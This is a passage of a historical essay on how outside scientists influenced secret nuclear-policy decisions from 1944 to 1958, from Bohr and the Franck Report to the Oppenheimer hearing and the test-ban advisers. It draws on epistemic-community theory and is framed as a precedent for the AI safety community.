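# How much outside technical experts can shape closed state decisions on AI risk

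## What influence over a closed decision means and how it can be measured

Since the Second World War, scientists and other technical specialists have tried to influence government decisions about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and missile defence. Many of those decisions were made in secret by a few people. The AI safety community, a loose group of researchers and policy specialists in universities, nonprofits, companies and government, now faces the same problem. It works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and much of what it wants depends on choices made by a few officials in Washington, London and Beijing. The Cold War scientists are the obvious precedent, but how useful that precedent is depends on what they changed. This is hard to establish, because a government can listen to an expert, agree, and still do only what it was already going to do.

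### Closed decisions and outside experts

The idea of a closed decision owes much to C. P. Snow, the British novelist, scientist and civil servant. Snow's novels often refer to "closed politics", which Borins explains as politicians and public servants conferring in confidence and announcing the result only once it is settled. Snow applied the idea to science in his Harvard lectures, *Science and Government*. He complained, in a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis, that "a handful of men" make the most important choices of an industrial society in secret, without first-hand knowledge of what those choices rest on. A reviewer in The Spectator (1961) attributed the secrecy either to security or to science so difficult that very few people could choose intelligently, and added that such decisions are in practice irreversible.

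A closed decision is one that a few officials make, usually using secret information and with little outside review. Closure comes in degrees. A treaty that needs a legislature's consent is less closed than a weapons programme in a classified budget. A decision may also be only partly closed, as when officials settle the options in private before a public debate over which to pick.

Experts can influence decisions made in secret. Snow's cautionary tale was about Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, and the saturation bombing of German cities. The reviewer in The Spectator agreed with Snow that the policy won partly because Lindemann backed it and Churchill backed Lindemann. In *Scientist-Overlord*, Toulmin (1962) described the general worry that scientists advise on vital decisions with arguments that nobody explains, or could explain, to the electorate.

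An outside expert has recognised technical knowledge but no authority over the decision, and holds a main post outside the bodies that take it. By this definition, Lindemann was an insider. A professor with a security clearance who teaches physics for most of the year and spends some weeks reading secret reports for a defence ministry is harder to classify. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, would not rule such people out, since she argues that expert networks may include government members and often work closely with governments. It seems best to treat the professor as an outsider with access, who can read the file and talk to the officials but cannot take the decision, and who would keep the university salary after a quarrel with the ministry. However, the professor cannot publish what is in the file, and the government can withdraw the clearance.

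How much influence outside experts appear to have depends on who counts as an outsider. If the term includes every scientist on the government payroll, outsiders get their way in a great many decisions. Excluding everyone with a security clearance, however, leaves out most of the scientists who had any involvement in nuclear decisions.

### Haas's theory of expert influence

The standard theory comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

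1. normative and principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
3. notions of validity, meaning internal standards for weighing and testing knowledge;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at those problems, presumably out of a conviction that human welfare will gain.

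This combination distinguishes an epistemic community from other groups. Economists form a profession because they share methods but not a political aim, whereas Keynesians could form an epistemic community. An interest group shares a political aim but not causal beliefs. Haas adds a demanding test. If anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would continue.

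Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's essay, and reports that hardly any identify an epistemic community by the four shared beliefs that define it. Most use the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice.

Haas's causal account has three parts: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Leaders face a problem they do not understand. They need someone to describe a physical or social process and the likely consequences of acting on it, and guesses about a rival's intentions will not help them much. Experts supply that description, which always involves interpretation and so reflects their own view of the world. Leaders may then work out their interests from the description, or the experts may tell them directly what their interests are. Finally, some experts take posts in ministries, advisory bodies or international secretariats,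 and their views persist after the original alarm has passed.

Leaders do not always notice how little they understand. Haas thinks that it often takes a crisis or shock to break institutional habit and make them look for help. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a limited period in which leaders want a new answer. Other scholars have added conditions, which Cross collects in a table. Experts persuade more easily when decision makers are unhappy with past policy, when the experts work on the terms of the debate before anyone debates the decision itself, when respected quantitative data exist, and when the advice fits the norms of existing institutions. The table also lists access to all the necessary top decision makers. For a closed decision, listing access as a condition comes close to assuming what needs to be explained. David Toke and Ronald Krebs, two critics whom Cross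 discusses, object that writers on epistemic communities too often take access for granted, and their objection is strongest for closed decisions.

### Three routes to the people who decide

One way experts can influence a closed decision is through advisory access, a recognised role that lets them see restricted information and speak to the people deciding. Haas mainly had this route in mind. It puts the expert's argument in front of the right person at the right time, but it also lets that person choose the adviser and decide how long the adviser stays.

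Experts can also talk unofficially with their counterparts in a rival state. Diplomats call official negotiations Track I, talks between non-officials Track II, and unofficial talks that officials also attend Track 1.5. The best-known Cold War example is the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West starting in 1957. An expert who persuades a counterpart at such talks influences the rival state's policy only if that counterpart can then persuade someone in their own government.

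The third route is public pressure, through the press, petitions, legislatures and elections. Haas accepts that experts can themselves create the shock that opens a policy window, when a scientific finding reaches the news and alarms the public and officials at the same time. Experts can use this route without being invited by officials. But campaigners often cannot see the secret facts that officials say they are basing the decision on, and public pressure works only where leaders have reason to fear the public. A state's domestic structure, meaning how centralised it is and how easily outsiders can reach those who decide, therefore strongly affects which route is worth trying.

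The routes also interfere with one another. An adviser who goes to the newspapers may lose the post, and one who stays silent to keep it gives up the public route.

### Being heard and changing the outcome

People who claim that experts influenced a decision may mean different things. The weakest claim is that officials heard the experts. A stronger claim is that the experts put a new question or option on the agenda, and a still stronger one is that they changed a government's position. The strongest is that they changed the outcome, so that the state signed, cancelled or built something it otherwise would not have, or refrained from building something it otherwise would have. A government can change its position without changing the outcome, for instance if the other side refuses to sign.

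Scholars mix up these meanings too. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about environmental groups, complain that studies have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, use a stricter definition, under which outside groups have influence when they intentionally transmit information that alters what negotiators do.

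Campaigners use every one of these standards. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) draws on more than 40 interviews with activists, academics and funders who work on nuclear weapons. Guy Feugap, an activist in Cameroon, counted being included in discussions as impact, because the political establishment had not previously accepted that outside groups had a role in security policy. Oliver Meier, at a German think tank, cited a change in the terms of the German debate. Members of the campaign behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons cited the treaty itself. American and West European arms controllers with no tie to that treaty were gloomy because they measured success by agreements between nuclear powers, which were falling apart.

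Onderco observes that the treaty has not led to any disarmament, and its supporters reply that they wanted to change how people talk about the weapons. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. He also cites the scholar Keith Krause's suspicion that the easier a security issue is for civil society to focus on, the less likely it is to matter for anyone's safety.

Agenda-setting is still a substantial form of influence. Haas cites the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power. When perhaps a dozen people compare three options in a closed decision, whoever wrote the third option may have influenced the outcome more than anyone who argued about it afterwards.

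### Counterfactual influence

The strictest standard is counterfactual influence, the difference between what a state did and what it would have done without the experts. If two states had a 60% chance of reaching an arms agreement without the experts and a 70% chance with them, the experts' influence is ten percentage points.

Suppose that the states sign an agreement, and that the experts' presence had raised the odds of this from 60% to 70%. In 100 such cases, 70 would end in agreement, and 60 of those would have done so without the experts (assuming that the experts never wreck an agreement that would otherwise have succeeded). The chance that the experts made the difference in any one signed agreement is therefore 10 in 70, or about 14%. If they had instead raised the odds from 5% to 15%, their influence would again be ten percentage points, but the chance that they made the difference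 in a signed agreement would be 10 in 15, or about 67%. A signed agreement is therefore much better evidence of the experts' influence if almost nobody expected it than if it was likely all along.

Failure can make the experts' influence look smaller than it was. In the first example, 30 out of 100 possible histories end without a signature, even though the experts raised the odds of one by ten percentage points. Whether that increase is worth a career's work depends on the stakes, and it may well be for a decision that bears on nuclear war.

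Nobody can observe these probabilities, and the comparison is only as good as the imagined alternative. The result depends on whether we remove one physicist, whose argument a colleague might make a month later, or the whole field, without which the argument might never be made. Experts can also change the date or terms of an agreement that would have happened anyway. Their influence depends on timing too. Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, told Onderco that one of her papers had helped governments begin to discuss nuclear weapons as a humanitarian issue, but doubted that it would have done so ten years earlier.

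### Process tracing and its limits

Because nobody can rerun history, scholars reconstruct it through process tracing. *Process Tracing*, by Bennett and Checkel, defines the method as using evidence from within a case to judge between causal explanations of that case. The term comes from cognitive psychology, where it meant studying the intermediate steps in a person's thinking, and Alexander George brought it into political science in 1979. Researchers use minutes, drafts, diaries and interviews to establish who knew what, who said what to whom, and when the decision maker's position changed.

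Two kinds of evidence are most useful for judging whether experts influenced a decision. The first is a "hoop" test, which rules out any explanation that fails it. For example, the experts' memorandum did not cause the decision if it arrived after the leader had decided. The second is a "smoking gun", which strongly supports an explanation, though its absence does not refute it. An example would be a minute in which a leader gives up a stated position and repeats the experts' argument as the reason.

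Evangelista's *Explaining the Cold War's end* applies the method to a single decision, Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement at the United Nations in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops and allow Eastern Europe "freedom of choice". There are four competing kinds of explanation: Soviet economic and military decline, new ideas about security, the interests of domestic coalitions, and Gorbachev's own psychology. Evangelista advises studying the decision in as much detail as possible and also extending the period under study. Gorbachev had told the Politburo in July 1986 that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would no longer work, so an account that began in 1988 would miss this earlier shift. It would also miss the resistance to the policy if it ended with the speech, because that resistance surfaced only when officials had to carry the policy out. Evangelista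 then asks whether Gorbachev would have used force in Eastern Europe if the Soviet economy had been healthy. The explanations based on economic decline and on new ideas imply different answers.

Haas also asks the researcher to identify the community's members and beliefs, trace their activities, find the credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, and compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, before, during and after its activity.

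Influence over closed decisions is hard to measure. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many of the relevant sources on nuclear matters remain classified and that the achievements of informal diplomacy are hard to assess. Participants, or people close to them, wrote several of the existing histories. These writers know things that no archive holds, but they also have reason to remember their own part as decisive. Officials may instead understate outside influence because they forget where an idea came from. Kraft and colleagues also say that historians know far more about the scientists who advised governments on strategy than about those who disagreed with them.

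The choice of cases also makes influence hard to measure. Cross finds that most research on epistemic communities looks at one case at a time. Anthony Zito, one of the scholars she surveys, admitted to picking the European Union's acid rain policy as an easy test. People write books about famous successes, but seldom about meetings that led to nothing. Reading only about the successes can show what influential experts did, but not whether unsuccessful experts did the same.

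### Power, interest and the choice of experts

The main rival explanation holds that states act on power and interest, and that leaders pick the experts who agree with them. On this view, an adviser's success shows that the leader wanted that advice. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues that networks of scientists and physicians mattered on the Soviet side, but the publisher's description of the book acknowledges that many observers think their influence was negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War.

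There is good evidence that governments choose their experts. Dunlop studied disputes over growth hormones in cattle and a drug that raises milk yields. American and European expert communities read the same scientific evidence differently, and governments used the two readings to justify opposite policies. Haas himself concedes that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far their behaviour reflects experts' preferences, and that studies of science policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived at best. He writes that when experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the outcome. He also grants that some leaders consult experts to make a policy they have already chosen seem legitimate, and to have someone to share the blame if it fails.

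He does not grant that leaders always know their interests. If a government cannot tell whether a new weapon would make it safer, its interest cannot be used to predict what it will do, and whoever explains the weapon helps to define that interest. The two accounts are easiest to tell apart when a leader drops a settled position after hearing the experts, and no change in the balance of power or in domestic politics explains the shift. Such cases are rare, and mixed ones are more common. For example, if a president already wants a treaty and looks for a physicist to defend it, the physicist has little influence on the decision to negotiate but may have a good deal on what the treaty says.

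## The atomic scientists and the decisions they lost, 1944 to 1954

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had about as much standing as outside experts can have. A few of them could get a meeting with a president. They also knew about the project before Harry Truman, who learned of it only when he became president in April 1945. Between 1944 and 1950 the scientists tried four times to change what governments would do with nuclear weapons, and they failed each time. In the same period they won a fight in Congress over who would run atomic energy in the United States.

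### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England about the Manhattan Project, the secret effort to build the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the project's Los Alamos laboratory, later explained Bohr's reasoning in an essay for The New York Review of Books. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He thought atomic energy could be controlled only in an "open world", where no country kept military secrets. He expected the Soviet government to dislike this idea, so he wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to raise it with Stalin while the two countries were still allies. He thought the offer would look like coercion if they waited until the bomb was ready. Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*, quoted his own wartime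 warning that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

Bohr worked only through private introductions. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British uranium project, pressed Bohr's case in London, and the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter took it to Roosevelt. According to johnw in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7*, Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and then gave him half of the promised hour on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent part of it bickering with Lord Cherwell, the Frederick Lindemann of Snow's cautionary tale, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Roosevelt was much friendlier. He talked with Bohr for an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed to agree that someone should approach the Soviets.

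Less than a month later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Very few people knew of the agreement. After Roosevelt's death the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy, which came with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

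Bohr had proposed telling Stalin, not the world, and Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had completely misunderstood Bohr. A memorandum from that week supports this. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, saw Roosevelt on 22 September and found him worried about whether Bohr could be trusted and how Frankfurter knew of the project. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) summarises Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war, which is nearly the reverse of what Bohr wanted. The next day, Bush recorded in the *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. But Bohr had lost his access to the president, and he never got to see Stimson.

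Even if Roosevelt had understood Bohr, it might not have changed the outcome. Churchill opposed any approach to Moscow. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had already sent Stimson their own paper on post-war control, and Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia. Officials inside the project therefore had similar worries independently of Bohr, and they did not move Roosevelt either. Oppenheimer, who thought Bohr's advice was wise, wrote that nothing known about Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked. By 1948 Bohr seems to have agreed. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989), Arneson, who was a State Department official in 1948, recalled asking Bohr about the chances of the Soviet Union accepting an open world. Bohr said there were none, but that a refusal would make the Soviets look terrible.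 Relations had been worsening for several years by then, so his answer does not settle what Stalin would have said in 1944.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of senior officials, to advise on atomic policy. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton assisted it. Participants disagreed about whether the committee had any say over using the bomb. Arneson, its secretary, recalled that Stimson kept that question for himself and General George Marshall. But *The Interim Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) quotes notes showing that the committee agreed on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning. Groves later said that the committee existed mainly to show that civilians had shared in the decision.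 Compton thought it "a foregone conclusion" that the United States would use the bomb.

On 31 May, Lawrence suggested a demonstration. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would take away the weapon's shock value.

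When Compton told scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory what the committee had decided, seven of them, led by James Franck, wrote a reply. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked for a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The scientists meant their argument to persuade readers whether or not they believed in international control. If control was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it needed. If it was impossible, revealing the bomb would start an arms race at once, and the United States would do better to keep rivals guessing for the five or six years it needed to build a substantial stockpile. The scientists estimated that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

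This foresight did not help them. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where one of Stimson's aides falsely said that the secretary was out of town, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts in *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb would save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists.

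The scientific panel, whose members were at least as eminent as Franck, then gave officials a good reason to ignore the Chicago report. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told Stimson on 16 June that scientists disagreed, but that the panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems.

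The panel had less success where its advice went against existing plans. It wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. The Interim Committee had earlier recommended secrecy until after the attack, but on 21 June, apparently because of the panel's advice, it agreed that Truman should raise the subject with Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference. This change had almost no effect. At Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

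Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, also tried to reach the president directly. Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and written the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, urging Roosevelt to start work on the bomb. Roosevelt died before Szilard could get a new memorandum to him. According to a Stanford University chronology, Szilard went to the White House on 25 May 1945, and an aide sent him to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum on.

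Szilard's next attempt, a petition dated 17 July with 69 co-signers, was milder than his earlier position. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves had insisted on the chain of command, so Szilard gave the signed copy to Compton, who gave it to Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. Groves held it until August, then Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

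Both documents fail a basic hoop test for influence because they came after the committee's 1 June recommendation to use the bomb. The signers may still have been punished for trying. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later government lists that classify them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date their employment ended. He thinks officials used the lists for retaliation.

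### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima made the bomb public, governments could discuss international control openly. In October, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes said that he agreed most closely with Groves and that it was too early to discuss cooperation. Truman then agreed with the British and Canadian prime ministers to seek control through the United Nations, and senators began asking what "safeguards" would involve. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to plan for cooperation. Scientists' warnings to officials that the secret would last only five to fifteen years helped, but pressure from allies and the Senate probably did more to get the committee appointed.

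The scientists had far more influence on the plan's contents. Acheson's committee handed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, a public administrator. They included Oppenheimer, whom Arneson called their "chief teacher". *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), published in March and usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that an international agency should own and run all the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to plants making nuclear fuel. Oppenheimer thought this would make cheating much easier to detect. If countries could run such plants themselves, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for, but under an international monopoly any national plant would be a violation.

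The technical argument did persuade some officials. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada, which had its own uranium, at first wanted to leave the mines to national governments. After about three weeks chairing a United Nations working group on mining, he decided that the agency had to own and manage everything from the start.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Byrnes later called Baruch the worst appointment he had ever made. Baruch added a clause that barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of a country that broke the treaty. The consultants had thought this unnecessary, because the United Nations Charter already allowed states to defend themselves. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the Baruch Plan that summer, as a whole and in its parts.

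Baruch told Arneson some fifteen years later that the veto clause had been a mistake. Arneson, who spent two years on the American delegation, thought the clause made no difference, because Stalin would not accept anything that opened Soviet territory to inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects other explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, while Boudreaux argues that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. On any of these accounts, the consultants' original version would probably have failed too. Even the British disliked it, and they had secretly started a weapons programme that it would have banned. The scientists had largely written the American position, but this had not brought an agreement any closer.

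### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

By 1949 leading scientists had a formal role on the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. It advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that built the country's nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet test, the commission had to decide whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could destroy an area of 100 square miles or more. The committee met on 29 and 30 October and consulted, among others, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

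Its members advised against the programme. Most of them said the danger to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (excerpted in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*) and hoped that American restraint would set an example. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

The commission usually decided for itself whether to develop a new weapon, after consulting the Defense Department. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949) records that this time the commissioners said they could not settle the matter. Truman turned to Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, commission chairman Lilienthal and Acheson, who was by then secretary of state. Acheson talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, who all opposed the weapon, but they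 did not persuade him. Arneson, who advised Acheson, said everyone in Acheson's small group thought there was no real choice, because the Russians would certainly build the weapon if the United States did not. The diplomat George Kennan, who also opposed it, was not part of that group. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

Lack of access cannot explain this defeat, since Secretary of State Acheson had heard the case from the people best able to make it. Haas thinks uncertainty gives experts a chance to influence policy, and there was plenty of it. In August 1950, Los Alamos scientists still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible (*Status of the Thermonuclear Program*, 1950). But Acheson was worried about whether Stalin would hold back if the United States did, and physicists had no special knowledge of that. Scientists were also divided, and Teller campaigned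 hard for the weapon.

Oppenheimer later lost his position partly because of the advice. Lewis Strauss, who had supported the hydrogen bomb, became chairman of the commission in 1953, and the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance at the end of that year. The charges combined old Communist associations with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in private in the spring of 1954. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of the cross-examination by Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer. Robb read out the 1949 advice that "a super bomb should never be produced" and asked whether Oppenheimer took this to oppose only a crash programme. Oppenheimer admitted that it opposed the programme itself. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commission upheld the result in June.

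Other advisers could see that the government might use confidential advice it had requested as evidence against them years later, and that fame gave little protection. It is hard to know how much this changed what they said, because there is no record of the advice they decided not to give. Officials had treated Bohr and Szilard in much the same way, asking whether they were security risks instead of whether they were right. Groves even looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the Espionage Act. Civil servants had reason to be careful too. Arneson clashed with Strauss, the commission's chairman, over whether to announce the first Soviet thermonuclear test, and concluded that he could not do his job while Strauss disliked him.

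### Why Congress gave way

The scientists had done much better in public. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department supported the May-Johnson bill, which critics thought gave the military too much control over atomic energy. Its sponsors tried to push it through after a single day of hearings. Scientists from the wartime laboratories lobbied against it in Congress and the press, and formed the Federation of American Scientists. The Chicago group that wrote the Franck Report started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September, and in October Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson published "The Atomic Scientists Speak Up" in *Life* magazine. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

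Some of this might have happened anyway. Arneson thought the May-Johnson bill's sponsors had handled it very badly and that the administration was unhappy with it. The scientists also did not get everything they wanted. Congress gave the military a liaison committee, kept strict secrecy rules and cut off most exchange with Britain, so American policy moved further from Bohr's open world. Even so, Congress passed a law that met the scientists' main objection instead of the one the War Department had wanted. This is much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the four defeats.

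Officials had also learned to worry about scientists' anger. In November 1945 Groves's office ordered the destruction of Japan's cyclotrons, research machines that were no use for making a bomb. Arneson warned that this would further anger scientists who were already furious about the May-Johnson bill. His superior sent the order anyway, and the War and State Departments both later apologised. Only a few months earlier, an assistant had filed away a petition from seventy scientists without any consequences.

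The difference was partly procedural. A bill has a published text and a vote, and hundreds of legislators can hear the case against it, whereas Byrnes and Groves had each been able to keep a document from reaching Truman. The subject also helped, because in 1945 Stimson could reasonably think that physicists knew no more than he did about ending a war, but their views on how to run laboratories were harder to dismiss. There was also no war plan to interrupt. Publicity alone was not enough, since the Baruch Plan was also public and still failed. It needed Stalin's consent, and American scientists had no way to pressure him.

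Civilian control was also a smaller request, because the law changed who was in charge of the weapons without limiting their number. The new commission kept custody of the nuclear stockpile until 1951, when it handed a major portion to the military, but it kept building bombs throughout.

### Were prestige and access enough?

According to Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concludes from these failures that the only reliable way to influence a decision is to be the person who makes it. They say officials may ignore even someone who has expertise, good arguments, prestige and access, and Bohr is their best example. Szilard was prominent among the project's scientists from the beginning but never gained any real standing in the government.

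Langosco accepts a weaker version, that experts need to understand well the institutions they want to influence, but is not fully convinced by the stronger one. A reader of the review objected that generals had no reason to defer to Bohr and Szilard about using the bomb, because their expertise was in building it. The scientists' aims were also extremely difficult to achieve. Langosco mentions a study which concluded that even much better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. If so, Bohr's failure is weak evidence about whether private diplomacy works.

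The strong version also sets a standard that hardly anyone can meet. In September 1945 Stimson, the secretary of war, urged the Cabinet to approach the Soviet Union about controlling atomic energy. Most members opposed the idea, and he left office that month. If Stimson did not count as the decision-maker, only Truman did, so the strong version offers physicists little useful advice.

Scientists had influenced secret decisions earlier, when they were offering governments a weapon. Szilard's 1939 letter helped start the American work on the bomb, which Arneson says floundered until a British scientific committee reported that a bomb was feasible. These scientists had expertise and access, as Bohr did. But they were telling governments at war, or afraid of war, how to become more powerful, while Bohr, Franck and the General Advisory Committee were asking a government to give up an advantage.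 I think this difference explains more of their failure than any lack of access does.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler takes a more hopeful view of Szilard. In his account, Szilard remained outside both the government and RAND, the research institute that developed much of American nuclear strategy, but influenced people who had the access he lacked. About a decade before arms control ideas became prominent, Szilard foresaw the nuclear stalemate and proposed gradual reductions with separate totals for different weapons. He was also one of the first to oppose missile defence, and warned that an overwhelming ability to destroy the other side's weapons would be destabilising. The arms control community of the late 1950s and 1960s adopted many of these ideas.

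This is compatible with much of what Burja and Lerangis say, because the ideas still needed people in the right positions to act on them. But it suggests that an expert who loses a decision may still influence later ones. It is less clear how much credit Szilard deserves. Strategists studying the same weapons might have reached the same conclusions without him, and his having an idea first does not show that later policymakers got it from him.

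## Science advisers in the White House and the nuclear test ban, 1955 to 1963

Scientists had been losing influence in Washington since the late 1940s, and the quarrel over Oppenheimer sped up the decline. According to a LexisNexis guide to the science advisers' papers, scientists fought among themselves, spread their advice over too many government committees and lost their easy access to the Oval Office. But by the end of 1957 President Eisenhower had a committee of scientists in the White House. It helped start the talks that led to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. Hans Bethe, the physicist who led the committee's first study of testing, had wanted to ban underground tests too.

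### A second opinion for the president

Eisenhower had sought scientists' advice before. According to MIT, its then president, James Killian, ran 307 meetings of 42 scientists and engineers between September 1954 and February 1955 on how well the country could attack, defend itself and gather intelligence. But the scientists who had regular access to top officials worked mainly for the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission.

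Nuclear testing was becoming a public issue. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. In 1957 more than two thousand American scientists signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling for an international agreement to stop testing. That June, Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, from the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, met Eisenhower and told him that further tests could produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, compared Eisenhower's press conferences before and after the meeting, a week apart, and found his support for a halt more cautious in the second. He had no scientists on his own staff who could have assessed the claim about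 clean bombs for him.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Eisenhower soon met with an existing scientific advisory committee chaired by Isidor Rabi (Rigden 2007, *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*). Since 1951 this committee had been able to reach the president only through the head of the Office of Defense Mobilization. In November Eisenhower made Killian his special assistant for science. He also enlarged the committee and moved it to the White House, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee*. Eleven of the eighteen members of the new President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) were physicists.

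Sputnik gave scientists who wanted a test ban a chance to influence policy, though it had nothing to do with nuclear testing. Americans were alarmed about missiles and about falling behind in science, and the president now wanted scientific advice of every kind.

PSAC was independent of the weapons programme, but it had members who knew the programme well. One member, Herbert York, ran the Livermore laboratory, and Bethe headed the panel that analysed Soviet tests for the Atomic Energy Commission. Bethe was an outsider, a professor at Cornell, but he had access to the same evidence as Teller and could use it to answer him. The Chicago scientists of 1945 could not have answered Stimson's advisers in this way.

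The committee got its chance at a National Security Council meeting in January 1958, when John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained that nuclear tests were reducing support for the United States abroad. Killian, whom Eisenhower had invited, offered a technical study. Bethe chaired the working group, whose other members were nearly all officers or government employees from the weapons and detection programmes. Most of them began as sceptics, in Bethe's view, but came to think that further testing would mainly help the Soviet Union to catch up.

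According to Lay's summary in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the existing American detection system could register almost any underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) but could not identify it as nuclear. The group designed a better system, with 24 stations in the Soviet Union and mobile inspection teams. With this system in place, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve any but its small weapons by testing without a great risk of detection, according to a State Department text of the findings. Bethe (1958) told Killian that every member agreed, including those from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Central Intelligence Agency.

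The report made no recommendation, but after meeting in Puerto Rico in April, PSAC advised Eisenhower to finish the tests planned for that summer and then risk a suspension.

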